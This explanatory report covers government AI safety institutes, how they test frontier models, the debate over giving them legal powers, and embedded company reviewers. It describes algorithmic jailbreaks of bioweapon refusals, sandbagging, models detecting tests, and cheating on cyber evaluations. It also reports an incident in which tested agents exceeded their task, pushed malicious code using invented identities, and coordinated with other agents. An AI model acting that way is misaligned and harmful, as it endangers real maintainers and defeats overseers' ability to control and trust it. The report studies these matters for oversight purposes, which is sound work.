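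The New York Times watched one of the safeguard tests. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. By May 2026 the institute had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested.

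Private evaluators do similar work, but a government body can also use secret intelligence. The AI Security Institute considers this one of the main advantages of state testing. For instance, if the security services know which step people usually fail at when they try to build a weapon, testers can check whether a model helps with that step.

The institutes don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated that this Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier in general capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and found a smaller gap. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months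 for most of 2025. Governments can use these estimates to judge roughly how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model acquires a dangerous hacking skill in January, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar skill by the summer.

Much of the institutes' research is about making such tests more reliable. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free set of software tools for testing models, which companies, academics and other governments now use. It has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The institutes also look for better safeguards. In October 2026 the British institute reported that removing dangerous data before training is an effective safeguard for open models that work with proteins, though someone who trains the model further may be able to undo it. It also runs the £27 million Alignment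 Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project's first round funded proposals from 60 teams.

The American centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST, does more work on guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone with a harmful task. In an invented example, 30 out of 100 novices can plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 10 out of 100 can do it with an ordinary web search, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The result depends on who the novices are, how long they have and what else they may use, so testers need common methods before they can compare models.

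In October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It hopes these will later inform formal standards, but writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

Ministers also use the institutes as advisers. When the British government considered stronger protections against autonomous agents in September, Narayan said the institute would supply evidence and technical expertise. The institute's evidence included its finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

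### How Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview

The British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows how an evaluation works. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the company feared people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world.

The British institute first needed access to the model, and it was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies that have agreed to share models before deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not give the terms of Anthropic's agreement, such as how long the testers had. A little more is public about the agreements that the American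 centre signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that they cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards.

A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it, so testers need to remove safeguards. The British institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block hacking. But its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, so they have to judge a model mainly by what it does.

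The testers then gave Mythos Preview a series of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Each challenge tests a separate skill. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

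Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven failures must have stopped after about 18 on average, a little over halfway.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were equally likely to succeed and didn't affect each other, three successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The test is much better evidence that the model can take over this kind of network than it is of how often it would succeed.

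The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, in the open letter *AI cyber threats*, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), by the industry body techUK, linked the warning to the institute's results. An institute with no legal powers had therefore informed a national warning within about a week, faster than most regulators could have acted.

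The public evaluation does not record what the institute told Anthropic. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that the institute usually shares any problems with the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. This works well for a gap in a safeguard, because the developer can close it and the testers can try again. A general hacking ability is harder to deal with, because the same skill helps defenders find and repair flaws. The developer's main choice is who may use the model, and Anthropic had already restricted access.

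The institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. But outsiders can't tell how many faults the institute has found or how many of them developers have fixed.

### What the test could not show

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems if given access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

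*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test sets only a lower bound on capability, so a failure doesn't prove that a model is incapable. For example, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first, so the result shows little about its ability to attack the equipment. The model's performance was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected a higher limit to produce better results.

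Testers have to check how a model passed a challenge, because it can score a point by finding a shortcut, without showing the skill the challenge was meant to measure. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Checking for it means reading the record of what the model did, which takes longer as tasks grow to millions of tokens.

Models may also behave differently if they know they are being tested, and this is difficult to hide from them. In an experiment published in April, the institute placed an AI agent in a closed test environment and took precautions to hide who was running it. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. A model with that information could hide a dangerous ability or behave unusually well, so testers should trust reassuring results least.

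### The institute's own incident

In late July 2026, some of the agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing on two simulated networks acted against real people and organisations. The institute was testing seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a human attacker has, and it had switched off the developers' filters. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions.

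In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used them. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

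Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These figures are only weak evidence that Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because most of the actions came from one connected line of activity and some agents built on the work of earlier ones.

The institute accepted part of the blame. Some of its instructions were wrong and led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond it. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

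Monitoring was also inadequate. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security systems detected unusual traffic leaving the test network. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They told GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, and helped it remove what the agents had left there. The institute published its account in August and asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for an independent review.

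The AI Security Institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests. Over the next two months it restricted the agents' internet access, introduced monitoring that can block an action during a test, and changed how it designs evaluations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

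The incident also led to a new kind of test. In September the institute put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into simulations where it could attack a software project without permission. The model did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such simulations let testers study the behaviour without exposing a real maintainer to it.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's public mission more than its research. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle still warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has continued to study risks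 from the models themselves, including by testing whether they would sabotage research on AI safety.

The British body with the most expertise in testing AI leaves discrimination in hiring or lending to regulators. IAPS reports that some analysts have criticised the first institutes for neglecting fairness and bias.

The American change was more political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre must now "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It must also evaluate American and foreign systems for risks such as hacking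 and biological and chemical weapons.

In 2026 the American body signed new testing agreements with three leading developers and published evaluations of several models. This work doesn't fit well with the earlier argument by the Australian blog hey.paris that the body had become mainly a means of getting AI systems to market faster. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* notes that the body had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the new administration's priorities.

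Promoting American AI still conflicts with measuring how good its Chinese rivals are. In July the centre tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Readers have more reason to trust this result because the British institute took part (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

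By October 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee would require the commerce secretary to establish a centre for AI security. Putting the centre in statute would make it harder for one official to remake.

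### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member.

The members run joint tests partly to find out why their results differ. In the exercise published in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. Small choices can change a test's outcome. If one institute lets a model use 10 million tokens and another allows 100 million, the second may report a dangerous ability that the first never saw, and the developer could then quote whichever result it preferred.

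By February 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the joint work fairly accurately, though it drops "safety", which the American administration had already removed from its own institute's name. That month the members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled, and they met in Seoul in July to continue the work.

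Pairs of countries can cooperate more closely than larger groups, because two institutes can share sensitive results more easily than ten can. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain also made agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. Even when only two countries are involved, a developer may object to giving the second government access to its model.

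### The institutes compared

The budgets in this table cover different periods and activities, so they give only a rough idea of each body's size.

| Body | Parent body | Budget or staff | Main task | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About 100 staff; £360 million in government funding | Testing and research on extreme risks | None over developers |
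| US: CAISSI, formerly CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | About $10 million for 2026 | Testing for national security risks; voluntary standards | None over developers |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Roughly 30 staff in 2025 | Guidance on testing and safety | None over developers |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | Testing and policy research | None; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
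| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 | Research on testing and safeguards | None over developers |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | About 200 million rupees for all the mission's work on safe AI | Coordinating research at universities and other partners | None over developers |
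| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Research on advanced AI risks | None over developers |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | Monitoring, testing and sharing information | None; the government plans a separate regulator |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict sales and impose fines |

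The AI Office is the exception because a developer cannot lawfully refuse its requests. But its staff spend much of their time on legal and policy work, so its larger headcount doesn't mean it tests more models than the British institute does.

An institute with a small budget and no early access to new models can't do much to prevent the release of a dangerous one, but it can still do useful work on problems that British or American testers are likely to miss. For example, hey.paris suggests that Australia's institute could check how the AI systems the Australian government already uses handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. This testing doesn't require a developer to share an unreleased model.

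Early access to models is valuable but not guaranteed, even for the British institute. Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview in April, but the Financial Times later reported that the company had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

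## Should AI safety institutes have legal powers?

Britain's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without sharing it with the institute, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other models. Two months later a committee of MPs called for new legal powers and for a regulator separate from the institute.

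### How Britain gained access and lost it

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute before release. By May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee doubted that all of them were doing so. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that refused and publish its reasons. It called the institute's staff an "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News.

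The evidence for the finding was weak. Computer Weekly traces the finding to reports by the news site Politico, so it is better evidence of MPs' distrust of the arrangement than of how many models the institute had missed.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that Labour's promised bill would have made the companies' commitments binding and turned the UK's AI safety institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run. The bill never appeared, and the safety institute is still a directorate of the science department.

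The institute's access to models improved anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview. But in early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. In the same week, OpenAI let the institute test its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

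On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and defended the policy "because they're American companies". The request apparently covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models. The companies had launched these models on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

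The administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. By then customers had been using the September models for more than two weeks, so a British test could no longer give early warning.

A British statute would have helped with only some of these models. A duty to submit every model sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to Americans. A duty to submit it anyway would have required an American company to ignore a White House request, and the company would probably have sided with its own government. A duty tied to British sales could have worked better for the models launched on 22 September. The companies could have honoured the American request and delayed the British launch until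 the institute had finished its tests.

### What the MPs recommend

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after an unusual hearing. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and senior officials.

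The committee praises the institute's work but stresses that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists access to models and the power to halt a deployment as separate gaps, and Parliament could fill either without the other. The committee recommends a separate regulator, which would mean that the researchers who test a model would not also decide whether to penalise its developer.

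Parliament would first have to deal with another of the ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or set risk thresholds. The committee thinks such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A regulator that started work without a definition of acceptable harm would have to write one during its first dispute, and the developer would reasonably complain that it could not have known the rule.

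Governments normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. Ministers have already indicated their preference. In September, Narayan (2026) assured the committee's chair that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks, but he proposed no British law requiring developers to give those experts access. A week later, Reynolds opposed a testing duty.

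Burnham also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The funding can pay for more testers, but it doesn't require developers to give them access to models.

Parliament could keep the present arrangement, add a right of access, or also create a regulator that can block a release:

| Design | Access to unreleased models | Who can block an unsafe model | Closest example |
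|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adviser | Only if the developer agrees | Nobody | Britain's institute today |
| Institute with a right of access | The developer must grant it | Nobody | The amendment that British ministers proposed in October, though it would give the power to ministers |
| Institute beside a regulator | The developer must grant it | The regulator | No exact example: Australia plans a separate regulator with penalties, and the European Commission can restrict sales but also runs the office that evaluates models |

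### An adviser with voluntary access

Developers will tell an institute that only advises them things they might hide from one that can penalise them. After agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests acted against real people, Anthropic studied the records of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its task. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate report by the institute. If the institute had been able to fine Anthropic over the incident, the company's lawyers might have advised it to publish much less. The institute's new research agreement with Google DeepMind also depends on voluntary cooperation.

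Voluntary testing is least reliable for the most dangerous models, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most to gain from refusing a test or offering the model two days before release. The institute also has a reason to criticise gently, because an offended company can withhold its next model. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

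Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms develop, for instance by setting requirements that an accreditation body could use to certify them, and to do more research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. This work would be useful, and no foreign government could easily interrupt it, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

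### A legal right of access

Parliament could require a developer to give the institute each frontier model for, say, 30 days before selling it in Britain. The law could also require the developer to switch off the model's safeguards for testing and supply its own test results. The institute would report its findings, but the developer could still release the model after the 30 days.

Britain already investigates air accidents in a similar way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a legal right to examine wreckage and flight data, so its investigators don't have to stay on good terms with a manufacturer to see the evidence. The branch makes safety recommendations, and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. However, investigators usually start work after a crash, when everyone agrees that something went wrong, whereas the institute would have to persuade people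 of a harm that has not happened.

If the institute had a legal right to access models, it could publish criticism without the risk that a developer would refuse it access for the next test. A careful developer would also no longer lose time to a rival that refuses testing, because both would have to submit their models.

The main difficulty with legal powers is that testing depends on help from a company's engineers, and a law that forces the company to hand over a model can't make them helpful. Testers often need to ask how a safeguard works or why a model fails at a task. A resentful developer could deliver the model on the last permitted day and answer only the questions the law requires it to. The institute could then see more models but understand each of them less well. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a minimum testing period and requiring a named engineer to assist.

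Legal powers could also affect whether staff stay. The institute recruits people who could earn more at an AI company, and some may leave if their work shifts from research to inspection. But researchers who join to study unreleased models may also leave if companies stop sharing them. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

A right of access also needs a penalty for refusal, and an institute that imposed the penalty itself would have to punish the companies it works with. The October amendment avoids this by leaving the penalties to ministers. If the penalty were a ban on British sales, ministers could block sales by a developer that refused a test, but not by one whose model failed it.

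### A technical institute beside a regulator

A regulator with power to block a release could act on a dangerous result, which neither of the other designs allows. The developer would have a financial reason to fix a fault before launch, since it would lose sales while it argued. The regulator could also take responsibility for AI problems that existing regulators leave to one another. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, concluded that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them.

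Supporters of separation hope that developers will stay candid with the institute if a different body makes the decisions, but this is only partly convincing. A developer will treat the institute's researchers as investigators if they have to pass everything they learn to the regulator, yet the regulator can't act if they pass on nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to require a referral only when a result crosses a published danger threshold, and to let the institute and the developer fix lesser faults in private. The two bodies would also need rules on secret material. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) lists classified information and coordination with regulators among the questions about institutes raised at an expert workshop.

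Companies could also capture the regulator, which would depend on them for much of its information and recruit from the same small group of specialists as they do. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has expressed concern that Matt Clifford, the chair of a public research agency and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was appointed to a global lobbying role.

Political pressure may be harder to avoid than recruitment problems. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that one of his first acts as AI minister was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips to be installed in Britain. A minister who needs the industry's investment may not want a regulator to block one of its products. An independent board, published decisions and a waiting period before staff can join a developer would help. The present institute is exposed to the same pressures, but a developer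 would gain more by influencing a body that could block its product.

### When the institute and a developer disagree

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. The institute finds that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The developer replies that its filters block such requests and that the novice could find the information elsewhere.

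Under the voluntary arrangement, the institute shows the developer how it obtained the instructions, and the developer may fix the filters. If the developer still thinks the risk is acceptable, it can release the model. The institute can tell ministers, who can warn health services and ask the American government to intervene. That government has shown that it can force a developer to withdraw a model. A detailed public warning could lead criminals to the flaw and might end the developer's cooperation.

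With a right of access, the institute could demand the developer's own tests of the filters, which might settle the argument. If the tests didn't settle it, the institute could publish a careful summary without fear of losing access to the next model. Customers could then postpone buying, and the European Commission could open its own evaluation, but the model would still go on sale.

A regulator could delay the release for 14 days while a second team repeated the test and the developer presented its case. It could then allow the release, require better filters, or limit who may use the model. The developer should be able to appeal, because the institute will sometimes be wrong.

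Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that the test detects 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones (all invented figures). It will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones on average, so only about a third of the flagged models are dangerous. A second, equally accurate test of the flagged models would flag about 4 dangerous ones and 1 safe one, so about four-fifths of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. The improvement will be smaller if the two tests use similar methods, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

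These figures support a short delay after one bad result and a longer block only after independent confirmation. If a regulator permanently banned every model that had one bad result, most of the banned models would be safe.

Repeating a test doesn't help if both sides accept the result but disagree about its cause. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers may have trained the newer models better, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they will act outside tests.

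The law would therefore have to state who carries the burden of proof. In a dispute of this kind, the model is released if the regulator must prove it dangerous, and delayed if the developer must prove it safe. It seems sensible to put the burden on the developer for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. For a model on the developer's own servers, the regulator could reasonably carry the burden if it can monitor the model after release and suspend it quickly.

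Any British power would be limited because it would mostly affect British customers. In the earlier hypothetical, where a country supplies 3 per cent of a model's profit, a two-week delay would cost the developer only $4.2 million. A developer that disputed the finding would probably release the model abroad while British customers waited. Someone overseas could then use it to help start an epidemic that still reached Britain.

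Narayan told MPs in July that Britain could gain more leverage over the next five years by diversifying its chip suppliers and developing its own strengths, such as chip design. Until then, a British block would protect the country mainly if the United States or the EU also acted. A right of access is the better first step, because the institute can use its findings to persuade those governments to use powers Britain lacks, and to help hospitals and other services prepare if those governments don't act.

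## Who checks companies' safety claims and learns of incidents?

A government institute usually tests a model shortly before release, if the developer shares it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let private reviewers work inside their offices and examine how the companies train and monitor models. The companies invited these "embedded assessors" and can choose not to invite them back. Illinois will require large developers to undergo outside audits from 2028, and California, New York and the EU require developers to report certain incidents to officials.

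### Why reviewers want to work inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

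Apollo Research's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before outsiders normally receive a model, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo Research was seeking embedded work when it published this argument, but the example supports it well.

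### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have company equipment and desks at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, though they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

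OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work.

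Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

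| Arrangement | What the reviewer examines | An important restriction | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk assessments and the evidence behind them | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it | No |
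| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | The first phase covers only that run | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI | No |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Whether a large developer obeys the state law and follows its own framework | The auditor can't reject a framework for allowing too much risk | Yes |

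Anthropic's terms are better on access. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. This is a useful safeguard, because the directors would still see an embarrassing passage if managers removed it from the public version. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness, because outside testers most need embedded access to those models.

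Apollo Research may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work, so readers will at least know where a report has gaps. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The Illinois audit will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while METR can also judge whether the framework is adequate. If a framework required one afternoon of testing for biological risks and the developer did it, an auditor would have to report that the company complied, but METR could say that an afternoon was far too short. However, a developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can stop working with it, whereas a large developer in Illinois must have an audit every year. A law that combined the two approaches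 would require developers to give reviewers access and let reviewers question the framework itself.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report concluding that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their review, though Anthropic did neither.

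The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

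This shows what outside review can add. Someone who read only the public report would have learned that the risk was low, which METR thinks is probably right, but would have overestimated the monitoring. The review also shows why the reassurance may not last. If the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, the argument weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards.

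METR has also changed what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

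METR based its November review on far more evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

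Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since a detailed account of how one company accelerates its research could worsen the race between companies. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. A second reviewer with the same access would help, because the public could at least see whether two independent teams reached the same conclusion.

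Some findings depend less on judgement. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In the autumn a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. These are easier to resolve than a disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, because the company can fix them and ask the reviewer to try again.

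### Who chooses, pays and accredits the reviewer?

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, but the accord does not define who qualifies as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, notes that it also omits what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. A developer could even hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the omissions are easy to confirm from the accord.

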